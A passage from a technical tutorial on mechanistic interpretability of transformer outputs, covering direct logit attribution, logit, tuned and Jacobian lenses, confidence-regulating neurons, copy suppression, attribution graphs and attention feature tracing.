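Here $x$ is the final vector, $w_t$ is the token's row of $W_U$, and $b_t$ is a constant left over from the normalisation's bias. The softmax divides every $e^{\ell_t}$ by the same total, which cancels when we compare two tokens:

$$\frac{p_a}{p_b} = e^{\ell_a - \ell_b}.$$

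Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. Logits of 12, 11 and 5 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and −5, about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.001. A gap of 1 means odds of 2.7 to 1, and a gap of 3.56, the average gap between "Mary" and "John" in the name task, means odds of about 35 to 1. Both names could still be improbable, because the gap doesn't measure how they compare with other tokens.

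The same $\sigma$ divides every logit at a position. If we ignore the small constants $b_t$, a larger $\sigma$ brings the logits closer together without changing their order, so the model becomes less confident in the same top token.

### From current token to next token

The unembedding doesn't undo the embedding, even in GPT-2, which uses the same matrix for both. Ignoring normalisation, GPT-2's direct path from token $a$ adds the dot product of the two embeddings, $w_a \cdot w_b$, to the logit of token $b$, and the path from $b$ adds the same amount to the logit of $a$. It would therefore promote "Barack" after "Obama" exactly as much as "Obama" after "Barack", and for most tokens it would probably promote a repeat most of all. Other parts of the model have to move the vector away from the current token and towards the next one.

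To find where this happens, Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, fitted linear maps from each layer's activations to the token embeddings and to the final activations, and measured how much rotation each map needed. The first layer turned the activations sharply towards the final activations.

They then searched eight GPT-2 and Pythia models for the smallest set of weights that could predict the next token from the current one alone. They froze the weights and trained a mask that kept some and set the rest to zero, with a penalty for each weight kept. They did not mask the embeddings, the unembedding or the normalisation weights. In every model, the best subnetwork's losses on individual tokens correlated above 0.95 with those of a table of word-pair frequencies. For the full Pythia 1B model, the correlation was only 0.63, because it also uses earlier context.

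About 10 million weights were enough, regardless of model size. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings gave a correlation of 0.96. The first MLP layer held more of these weights than any other layer, and the subnetworks often reproduced the early turn towards the output. Removing the subnetworks from the full models made prediction much worse.

Finding such a subnetwork is by itself weak evidence that trained models use its weights, since the search also found some in randomly initialised models, particularly when Chang and Bergen added trained embeddings. The ablations are better evidence, although the same weights may also serve other functions.

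### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution splits the gap between two tokens into one contribution per part. Since $x$ is a sum of writes $\Delta_c$,

$$\ell_a - \ell_b = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_c (w_a - w_b)\cdot \Delta_c + (b_a - b_b).$$

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a position, an answer token $a$ and a comparison token $b$.
2. Run the model, and save every part's output at that position and the final $\sigma$.
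3. Subtract the two rows of the prepared $W_U$ to get $w_a - w_b$.
4. Take the dot product of this vector with each saved output and divide by $\sigma$.
5. Add up the results, including the embedding and the constants, and compare the total with the gap between the model's own logits. A difference beyond rounding means that a term is missing or that the weights were prepared incorrectly.

For "The keys to the cabinet", suppose that only three parts affect the gap between "are" and "is", and that $\sigma$ is 2:

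| Part | Before scaling | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "cabinet" | +0.3 | +0.15 |
| Head that copies the plural from "keys" | +2.4 | +1.20 |
| MLP layer | −0.7 | −0.35 |
| Total | +2.0 | +1.00 |

The gap is 1.0, so "are" is 2.7 times as likely as "is". The analyst can split the head's 1.20 by source token and the MLP layer's −0.35 by neuron.

The scale $\sigma$ doesn't change how components rank at a single position, but it affects comparisons between prompts. The same write contributes half as much to the logits when $\sigma$ is twice as large, so an average over many prompts should use each prompt's own $\sigma$. In ablations, holding $\sigma$ fixed is only an approximation.

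### Choosing the comparison token

A comparison with one rival token shows what decides between the two, but it misses parts that raise both logits. To find those parts, the analyst can compare the answer's logit with the average over the whole vocabulary, as Chen and colleagues do at the start of their backward tracing. This replaces $w_b$ with the average row of $W_U$. A very rare token then influences the average as much as a serious rival does.

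Another option is to weight the average by the model's own probabilities. With $\sigma$ fixed, a small change in $x$ changes the log-probability of $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \ln p_a}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(w_a - \sum_u p_u w_u\Big).$$

Take a part that adds 1 to the logits of "are", "is", "were" and "was" and nothing to any other token. If those four verbs already have 90% of the probability, the part's score for "are" depends heavily on the comparison:

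| Comparison | Score for "are" |
|---|---|
| "is" | 0 |
| Average token | about 1 |
| Average weighted by probability | 0.1 |

The part restricts the prediction to verbs but doesn't help choose among them. The actual change in the log-probability of "are" is about 0.07, close to the weighted score. But when the model gives almost all the probability to one answer, the weighted score of every part approaches zero, even for the parts that made that answer so probable. A sensible default is to compare against the closest rival when the choice is between two answers, and to add a comparison against the vocabulary average to see which parts narrowed the options to those two.

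### Reading the stream before the last layer

The logit lens, introduced in 2020, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream after an intermediate layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, note that this is equivalent to setting the output of every later layer to zero. The lens therefore shows a running total of direct contributions, divided by the scale at that layer. If $\sigma$ in the "cabinet" example is 0.5, 1.5 and 2 after each of the three parts writes in turn, the lens gives gaps of 0.6, 1.8 and 1.0.

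In GPT-2, these intermediate predictions move fairly steadily towards the final one. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens worked much worse in other models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 in their example. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

A plausible reading of an intermediate layer can still be biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged each layer's predictions over many texts and compared the result with the final layer's average. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. By comparison, the final predictions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

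A two-dimensional example shows how the lens can miss information. Say the unembedding reads "are" minus "is" from the first coordinate, but an early layer stores "plural" in the second. A later layer copies the second coordinate into the first. The early vector is (0, 1), so the lens gives a gap of 0, although the model will go on to predict "are". The missing step is the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

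which turns (0, 1) into (1, 1). Later layers may also add a large vector that is much the same on every input, and the final normalisation and unembedding are adapted to a stream that contains it.

### Trained and computed corrections

Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens corrects both problems with a matrix and a constant vector for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell).$$

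They train $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to make the lens's output as close as possible to the model's final prediction, and leave the model and its unembedding unchanged. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens in all the models they tested, and its bias was much smaller. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it.

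The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so it can use any information that helps, including information the model doesn't use. If the two-dimensional example had a third coordinate that was always 1 for plurals but that no later layer read, the tuned lens might still rely on it. Belrose and colleagues checked for this by removing the directions that most influenced the lens, and found that these directions also tended to have a large influence on the model.

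Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) computes the correction from the model's own later layers. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the matrix

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right],$$

which describes how a small change at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes the final vector at the same or a later position $t'$. The average runs over positions and 1,000 ordinary texts. The lens then unembeds $J_\ell h$ after normalising it. In the two-dimensional example, $J_\ell$ is exactly the missing matrix, and it would ignore the unused third coordinate.

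Because the average includes later positions, the J-lens shows what the model is disposed to say at some point, not only its next token. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "thoughts" in the middle layers and the next number in the last few layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) contrasts the J-lens with the tuned lens, which tends to skip unspoken intermediate steps and show the final answer.

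Barez and colleagues add that J-lens directions are useful for interventions, while the older lenses are mainly useful for reading. The J-lens still has vectors only for single tokens, and its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the model. It also takes more computation to prepare, because each text needs one backward pass per dimension of the stream (768 for a model as wide as GPT-2 small), although this only has to be done once.

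Two later versions are designed to reduce the noise. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* treats normalisation scales as constants and simplifies the backward pass through MLP layers, so that errors build up less. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" from layer 2, while the J-lens showed it from layer 14. Removing the R-lens direction for such intermediate answers reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction in nearly all the models tested, though the test used only 30 questions. In the smallest models, the R-lens readings were no better than the J-lens readings.

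Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that the J++-lens sorts activations into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian separately in each. It then weights the clusters by how well they reveal known intermediate steps, such as "heart" in a question about the chambers of the organ that pumps blood. This weighting requires labelled examples, which the J-lens does not need.

Researchers still use the logit lens alongside newer lenses. A LessWrong post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports that the J-lens did not bring the expected improvement on GPT-2. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose between scripts, uses the logit lens only in the last ten layers and treats the readings as evidence of what can be decoded, not of causation. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reads the same activations with both the logit lens and the J-lens. It uses ready-made lenses for Qwen and Llama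 models but fits a new one for an instruction-tuned Gemma model, because the available lens came from the base model.

For now, it seems reasonable to start with the logit lens in late layers, add a J-lens for the middle ones, and test any important reading by intervention. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* notes that the J-lens can show what variables a model represents but reveals little about how the model computes them.

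### Features that promote a particular word

At some point before its output, the model has to turn what it has computed into a word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces this step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a replacement model in which learned features replace MLP neurons. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin".

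Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", while features for "capital" activate a group that Lindsey and colleagues call "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals in general. This group and the "Texas" features together activate "say Austin", which raises the logit of "Austin". A Transformer Circuits Thread note similarly writes say(X) for a feature that causes the model to produce an output that triggers feature X. A feature for Austin is therefore different from a feature for saying "Austin", and only the second has to be active when the model is about to write the word.

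To test the steps, Lindsey and colleagues set each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal value. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model predicted other state capitals. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model predicted words that weren't capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model predicted "Sacramento".

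Direct logit attribution would give most of the credit to "say Austin" and little to "Texas", yet replacing "Texas" changes the answer. The experiment has limits. Setting a feature to a negative value is a stronger intervention than removing it, and a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" operates alongside the two-step route. The method also gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

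### Neurons that raise or lower groups of tokens

Single neurons can do a similar job. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) classifies neurons by the distribution of their direct effects on the vocabulary logits. Prediction neurons raise the logits of a related group of tokens, suppression neurons lower the logits of such a group, and partition neurons raise the logits of one large part of the vocabulary and lower the rest. In a GPT-2 medium model, one neuron raises the logits of years between 1700 and 2050, another lowers those of tokens containing an opening bracket, and a third raises those of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the rest.

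Three statistics are enough to search for them automatically. Skew measures whether the extreme values lie mostly on one side, and kurtosis measures how much a few extreme values dominate. For a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, idealised neurons would have these values:

| Neuron | Effect on logits | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +1 for 10 tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.0099 | 9.8 | 98 |
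| Suppression | −1 for 10 tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.0099 | −9.8 | 98 |
| Partition | +0.5 for half, −0.5 for the other half | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. For gated neurons, whose activations can be negative, the sign of the skew doesn't determine whether a neuron promotes or suppresses its group.

In five GPT-2 medium models trained from different random starting points, prediction neurons became more common after the middle layers, but suppression neurons outnumbered them near the final layer. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. Suppression neurons were far more active when the next token belonged to the group they suppress. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* suggests that they activate when, for example, a year is plausible but not certain, and that they offset earlier neurons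 that promoted years too strongly.

### Neurons that set confidence

One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium had an unusually long output vector, but its direct effects on the logits varied less than those of any other neuron in the model. Training penalises large weights, so the neuron probably had some use. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* found that activating it more strongly increased the final $\sigma$ and made the output less certain, but mostly left the correct token's rank unchanged. The paper called it an entropy neuron, after the standard measure of uncertainty in a distribution.

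*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explained how this works. Although $W_U$ has far more rows than columns, it maps about a dozen of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions almost to zero. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into those dimensions, so their output makes the final vector longer but barely changes any $w_t \cdot x$.

In the "cabinet" example, the gap before scaling is 2.0 and $\sigma$ is 2. If an entropy neuron writes a perpendicular vector whose entries have mean zero and a standard deviation of about 3.5, $\sigma$ rises to √(4 + 12) = 4. The scaled gap falls from 1.0 to 0.5 and the odds from 2.7 to 1.6, even though direct logit attribution gives this neuron a score of zero.

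Stolfo and colleagues measured the difference by replacing each neuron's activation with its average, once with $\sigma$ recalculated and once with $\sigma$ frozen. For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 small, the loss changed by about the same amount both times. For six entropy neurons, it changed much less with $\sigma$ frozen. They found similar neurons in models with up to 7 billion parameters, including LLaMA2 7B. These neurons also explain why the GPT-2 models without layer normalisation became overconfident, since writing into the ignored dimensions has no effect in those models.

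One use of such neurons is to limit the model's confidence when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. During the copy, they capped the activation of neuron 2378 in layer 11 at its average over the first 100 tokens. The entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been limiting the model's confidence. Forcing the induction head L5H1 to attend only to the first token greatly reduced the neuron's activation, and doing the same to two more induction heads brought it close to its level before the repetition. Induction heads thus raise the logit of the expected token and activate a neuron that limits confidence in it. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong.

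Token frequency neurons change confidence more directly, by moving the logits along a direction that represents how common each token is in the training text. When a model is uncertain, its predictions tend to approach those frequencies. In Pythia-410M, neuron 417 in layer 23 pushes the output towards them by lowering the logits of common tokens and raising those of rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies.

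### A head that suppresses copying

Attention heads can also correct predictions from earlier components. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components may promote "love" again by copying it. Head L10H7 in GPT-2 small then attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which raises the probability of "war". L10H7 is also one of the two heads that lower the correct name's logit in the name task.

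*Copy Suppression* tests this explanation from the weights. GPT-2 small's first MLP layer changes token embeddings so much that the paper uses its output, $\text{MLP}_0(W_E)$, in place of $W_E$. The two tables are

$$W_U W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E) \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_U W_{QK}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E).$$

The first shows that for 84.7% of tokens, the token is among the ten that the head lowers most when it attends to that token. The second builds its query from a token's unembedding vector, which represents a prediction of that token, instead of the embedding used in an ordinary QK table. For 95.7% of tokens, this query matches an earlier occurrence of the same token better than it matches any other token. The match was much weaker when the query represented the current token instead of a predicted one, which suggests that the result is not just similar vectors matching because GPT-2 shares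 its embedding and unembedding matrix.

To see how much of the head's behaviour this explains on ordinary text, the paper removes everything else. It keeps the head's output only from the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, as measured by the logit lens. From each of these, it keeps only the part that lowers the token's own logit. The score is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{restricted}}}{D_{\text{removed}}},$$

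where each $D$ is the average KL divergence between the normal output and the altered one. If removing the head's direct effect gave 0.100 and the restricted version gave 0.023, the score would be 77%.

The score was 76.9% with both the output and the sources restricted, 81.1% with only the output restricted, and 95.2% with only the sources restricted. The source restriction is fairly loose, though, and a stricter version that allowed the query to use only unembedding directions explained less. The paper also doesn't predict how strongly the head will act in a given context, so it explains L10H7's main behavior better than it explains when that behavior occurs.

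### Contributions that cancel and parts that score zero

Like erasure, copy suppression can put two parts near the top of a ranking even though they nearly cancel. This may be happening if the sizes of the contributions add up to far more than the gap, as with +6.0 and −5.5 for a gap of 0.5. The analyst can then ablate the earlier part and recalculate the later one's contribution. If that contribution shrinks towards zero, the later part was responding to the earlier one, and the two are best counted together.

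The running total from the logit lens can help find the layer where the cancellation happens. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses it to study models that count the letters in a word. It applies the lens before the attention layer and again before the MLP layer in each block, to see where the model starts to suppress the correct answer.

Conversely, Chen and colleagues note that direct logit attribution misses the influence of parts that work only through later ones. It would give the previous-token head in the hand-worked induction circuit a score of exactly zero and leave out much of the name circuit too.

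An ablation with the final $\sigma$ recalculated, and another with it frozen, usually show which problem is present:

| Direct contribution | Ablation, $\sigma$ recalculated | Ablation, $\sigma$ frozen | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Large | The part acts directly |
| Large | Small | Small | Later parts cancel it or make up for its loss |
| Large | Small | Large | The final normalisation makes up for its loss |
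| Near zero | Large | Large | The part acts through later heads or MLP layers |
| Near zero | Large | Near zero | The part acts through the final scale |

For the last row, the analyst should measure the change in loss or entropy. If two tokens are about equally likely, an entropy neuron can change the model's confidence in both without changing the gap between them.

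## Tracing information flow with learned features and parameter components

So far, the terms in the sum have belonged to heads, MLP layers and neurons, which are units defined by the architecture. Training doesn't restrict each unit to one function. Luger and colleagues found a clear example of a head with more than one function in Claude Haiku 3.5, using HeadVis, their tool for viewing a head's behaviour across ordinary text. Earlier research had linked this early-layer head to measuring line width, for which it attends from one line break to the previous one. In broader text, the head also joins words and numbers that the tokenizer has split. For example, it attends from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from "776" to "1" in "1776".

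The head's queries, keys and outputs fall into three clusters, one for each job, so these seem to be separate behaviours. But knowing this was not enough to predict what the head would do. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit they had not seen in its attention patterns or features.

An attention head can have several functions without superposition because it can write along a different direction for each one. A neuron always writes along the same direction, so if it has several functions, later layers need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish them.

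Several heads may also share one job, as the replacement attention layers of Jermyn and colleagues suggested. The group also trained sparse autoencoders on the value vectors of two layers. A single autoencoder for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate ones to reach the same error. This could mean that the layers share jobs, or only that they read much of the same information from the residual stream. In 2026, Luger and colleagues still knew of no confirmed case in a real language model where a behaviour could be understood only by studying several heads together.

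### The framework with features in place of tokens

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues had no way to extract features from superposition, so they described attention heads by what the heads do to tokens. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah describes the same heads using learned features. If X is a feature of the current token, prev(X) indicates that X was present one token earlier, and say(X) promotes an output that would activate X.

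| Head | What the OV circuit does | What the QK circuit matches |
|---|---|---|
| Copying head | X becomes say(X) | depends on the head |
| Previous-token head | X becomes prev(X) | mainly position |
| Induction head | X becomes say(X) | X in the query with prev(X) in the key |

An induction head may also match prev(Y) in the query with prev(prev(Y)) in the key, which gives the longer match described earlier.

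This explains why the eigenvalue test for copying works in small models. The token embeddings stand in for the features X, and the rows of the unembedding stand in for say(X). The product $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ therefore isolates the part of the OV circuit that turns X into say(X). In a copying head, this part is roughly diagonal with positive entries, so its eigenvalues are positive. In the middle of a large model, many features don't correspond to single tokens, so the test can't detect a head that copies them.

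To write the two circuits in terms of features, suppose a sparse autoencoder splits the normalised vector at position $j$ into

$$x_j = \sum_k f_k(j)\, d_k + b + \varepsilon_j,$$

where $f_k(j)$ is the strength of feature $k$, $d_k$ is its direction, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_j$ is the part that the autoencoder misses. The attention score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}\sum_{k,l} f_k(i)\, f_l(j)\; d_k^T W_{QK}\, d_l \;+\; \text{terms with } b \text{ and } \varepsilon.$$

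If a later feature reads along direction $e$, the head adds this much to its input:

$$\sum_j A_{ij} \sum_k f_k(j)\; e^T W_{OV}\, d_k \;+\; \text{terms with } b \text{ and } \varepsilon.$$

With 100 active features at each position, an attention score is a sum over 10,000 feature pairs, while the OV sum has only 100 terms per source position.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, turned these terms into rules for GPT-2 small. They trained an autoencoder on the output of every head and searched for pairs of input features that activate each output feature. For example, one feature in L0H0 mostly follows the rule "If … then". About 100 such rules each were enough to describe most features well, although the rules worked less well in later layers. The test was fairly easy because the rules only had to separate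 a feature's strongest activations from texts where it was inactive.

More than a quarter of the features in the first layer also had absence rules, in which one source token blocks the effect of another. For example, a head at "speaks" might give "Toronto" a score of 2 and each of four neutral tokens a score of 0. If "Toronto" adds 1 to an "English" feature at full attention, the head contributes 0.65. If the text also contains "Montreal", with a score of 4 and an effect of −0.2, the contribution drops to −0.05, mostly because attention shifts from "Toronto" to "Montreal". An analyst who looks only at texts that activate the "English" feature would never see this rule.

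### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph traces one prediction back through learned features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the six-step method behind the "Dallas" and "Austin" example.

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the MLP layers. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

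$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{m \le \ell} W_{dec}^{m\to\ell} a^m.$$

Here $a^\ell$ holds the feature activations at layer $\ell$, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training lowers the reconstruction error and penalises active features.

2. Choose a prompt and replace each MLP output with its imitation plus the remaining error, which stays fixed. Freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales as well. The result gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt, and each feature's input is now a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and errors.

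3. Compute those contributions, which are the edges of the graph. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$,

$$\text{edge}(s \to t) = a_s \sum_{\ell} e_t^T J_\ell\, d_s^\ell,$$

where $d_s^\ell$ is what the source writes at layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the direction the target reads, and $J_\ell$ adds up all the routes between them through heads and the residual stream. If a feature has activation 3, a head gives its position a weight of 0.5, and $e_t^T W_{OV} d_s$ is 2, this route adds 3 to the target's input.

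4. Prune the graph. Take the absolute value of every edge and scale the inputs to each node so that they sum to one. With these shares in a matrix $A$, the influence along routes of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

Pruning keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the chosen logit. It usually removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. Because influence is calculated from absolute values, two large contributions that cancel each other can both remain in the graph.

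5. Label the remaining features from texts that activate them, and group features that play the same role.

6. Change a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

For example, in the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59, one route works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature for "6 + 9", which supports sums ending in 5. Other routes estimate the size of the sum, and all the routes together give 95.

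A feature can't detect a sum such as 5 directly from the two numbers. Its input is one amount for the first number plus another for the second, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. To detect only the correct sums, the model needs intermediate features such as "6 + 9".

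Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the sign of some features' activations. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which kept the tens digit but ended in the 8 that 9 + 9 would give. Reversing the features for 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The separate routes therefore seem real, but the intervention doesn't simply swap one digit for another.

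### How much the graph captures

The transcoder is a poor substitute for the MLP layers if its errors aren't added back. In an 18-layer model, a transcoder with 10 million features gave the same top token as the original in 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the model predicted correctly with at most 80% confidence. The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%, with 235 features active per token.

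Adding the errors back makes the output exact but doesn't explain the errors. They enter the graph as nodes with no inputs, so tracing stops there. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal.

Matching the original model's output exactly also doesn't guarantee the right mechanism. Across pairs of features, the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature in the original model. Predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 when measured one layer later, but predictions got much worse over more layers. In case studies, the researchers also tended to choose the range of layers where an intervention had the largest effect. A successful test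 of this kind is better evidence for the general route than for the strength of any one edge.

### Explaining where the heads attended

The original graphs also left out the QK circuit. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continued with "Sally". The graph had an edge from "Sally" features to the "Sally" logit, but it didn't show that the model attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. Attending to a token because of the one before it is the central step in induction, which the 2021 framework could already explain in small models. The interventions couldn't reveal this step either, because they kept the attention patterns fixed.

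Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap by splitting attention scores into the feature pairs in the QK formula. They also needed to know which head carried each edge. If two features are ten attention layers apart and each layer has 12 heads, there are 13 choices per layer and about 138 billion possible routes. Kamath and colleagues therefore placed a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then spans only one layer, and head $h$ contributes

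$$a_s\, a_t\; A^h_{ts}\; d_t^T W_{OV}^h\, d_s$$

to it, where $A^h_{ts}$ is the attention from the target's position to the source's. The drawback is that effects through MLP layers are no longer linear.

In the "Aunt Sally" text, one group of heads linked an "Aunt" feature at "Aunt" to a "last token was Aunt" feature at "Sally". These heads attended to "Aunt" mainly because first-name features in the query matched key features for titles that precede a name. Other heads then attended from the second "Aunt" to "Sally". They attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

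To test this second step, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only from the keys of the chosen heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. This required changing about 3–10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, fewer than half as many changes were enough, so other heads had probably been compensating.

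An attention score often combines several matches. When a text contained the name "Aunt Mary Sue" and ended with a second "Aunt Mary", "Mary" in the query matched "token after Mary" in the key, and a feature for aunts and uncles matched on both sides. The cross terms were weak. If we ignore them, and the two query features have strengths 2 and 1, the key features have strengths 3 and 2, and the weights for the matching pairs are 0.5 and 1, the matches add 3 and 2 to the score, for a total of 5. Describing only the "Mary" match would leave out two fifths of that total.

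Knowing which head carried an edge can matter as much as knowing which features it connects. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Both graphs had edges from similar features on "banana", but different heads carried them. One group of heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and another when it didn't. The eigenvalues of W_QK were mostly positive in the first group and mostly negative in the second, which agrees with the feature analysis. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' queries changed the answer to "No".

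The method explains a token's attention score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. An analyst still has to find the important competing tokens by hand. Kamath and colleagues also left position out of their account of "Aunt Sally", so the account doesn't show how much the previous-token step depends on distance. In the grafted models described earlier, that step did depend on distance.

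### Finding matching directions without a list of features

An analyst who suspects that an attention head matches queries and keys on some property can look for that property directly. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (ICML 2026) does this by comparing how queries and keys vary together when the property matches and when it doesn't.

A simple case shows the idea. Let two independent properties, $y$ and $z$, each be 1 or −1, and let a head's queries and keys be

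$$q = y_q\, b_1 + z_q\, b_2, \qquad k = y_k\, a_1 + z_k\, a_2.$$

Among pairs where $y$ matches, the average of $q k^T$ is $b_1 a_1^T$ plus whatever $z$ contributes. Among pairs where $y$ differs, it is $-b_1 a_1^T$ plus the same contribution from $z$. Subtracting leaves

$$\Delta C_y = 2\, b_1 a_1^T.$$

The part due to $z$ cancels, and a singular value decomposition recovers $b_1$ and $a_1$, up to length, as the directions that represent $y$ in the queries and keys. A property with more possible values can take up several directions. If $z$ matched more often when $y$ matched, some of the contribution from $z$ would remain, so the analyst has to balance the other properties across the two groups.

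*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* reports such subspaces in large language models for categories of meaning and for binding, keeping track of which items in a text belong together. The method needs no autoencoder and leaves no unexplained error of that kind, but it can find only properties the analyst chose to compare.

### What heads do over broad text

Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to check whether descriptions of attention heads based on a few prompts hold more generally. One mid-layer head seemed to select answers to multiple-choice questions, because "correct answer" features in its keys matched query features that indicated the model was about to answer. But none of the texts that activated the head most strongly were multiple-choice questions. It also worked on sentiment labels and on dialogues between two speakers. In each case it found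 content that the model had marked as relevant and copied it.

These uses involve different features that are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but W_K maps the key features close together. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one general job, but they checked only a few examples and have no description precise enough to test on every text.

Another head links places that don't belong together. It was tested on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, when one of them didn't. The country token attended most to the foreign city 98% of the time. With averages subtracted, a country's query had a mean cosine of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a cosine of 0.17, so W_Q and W_K turn a positive similarity into a negative one.

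Ordinary text was much harder to interpret. In a passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambian features onto the "a", which the later head then read through its keys. This is K-composition, which isn't visible from the tokens alone. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08. But many other examples for this head didn't clearly fit the pattern, so the city test shows only part of what the head does.

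### Splitting the weights themselves

All these methods begin with activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a paper by researchers at the AI company Goodfire and elsewhere, split the weights instead. They write each matrix as a sum of subcomponents, each of which reads one direction $v_c$ and writes another direction $u_c$:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^T + \Delta.$$

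A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The remainder $\Delta$, which training keeps small, makes the sum exact. Unlike the directions in a singular value decomposition, the subcomponents don't have to be perpendicular.

A separate network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, with a value $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The method then replaces the weights with

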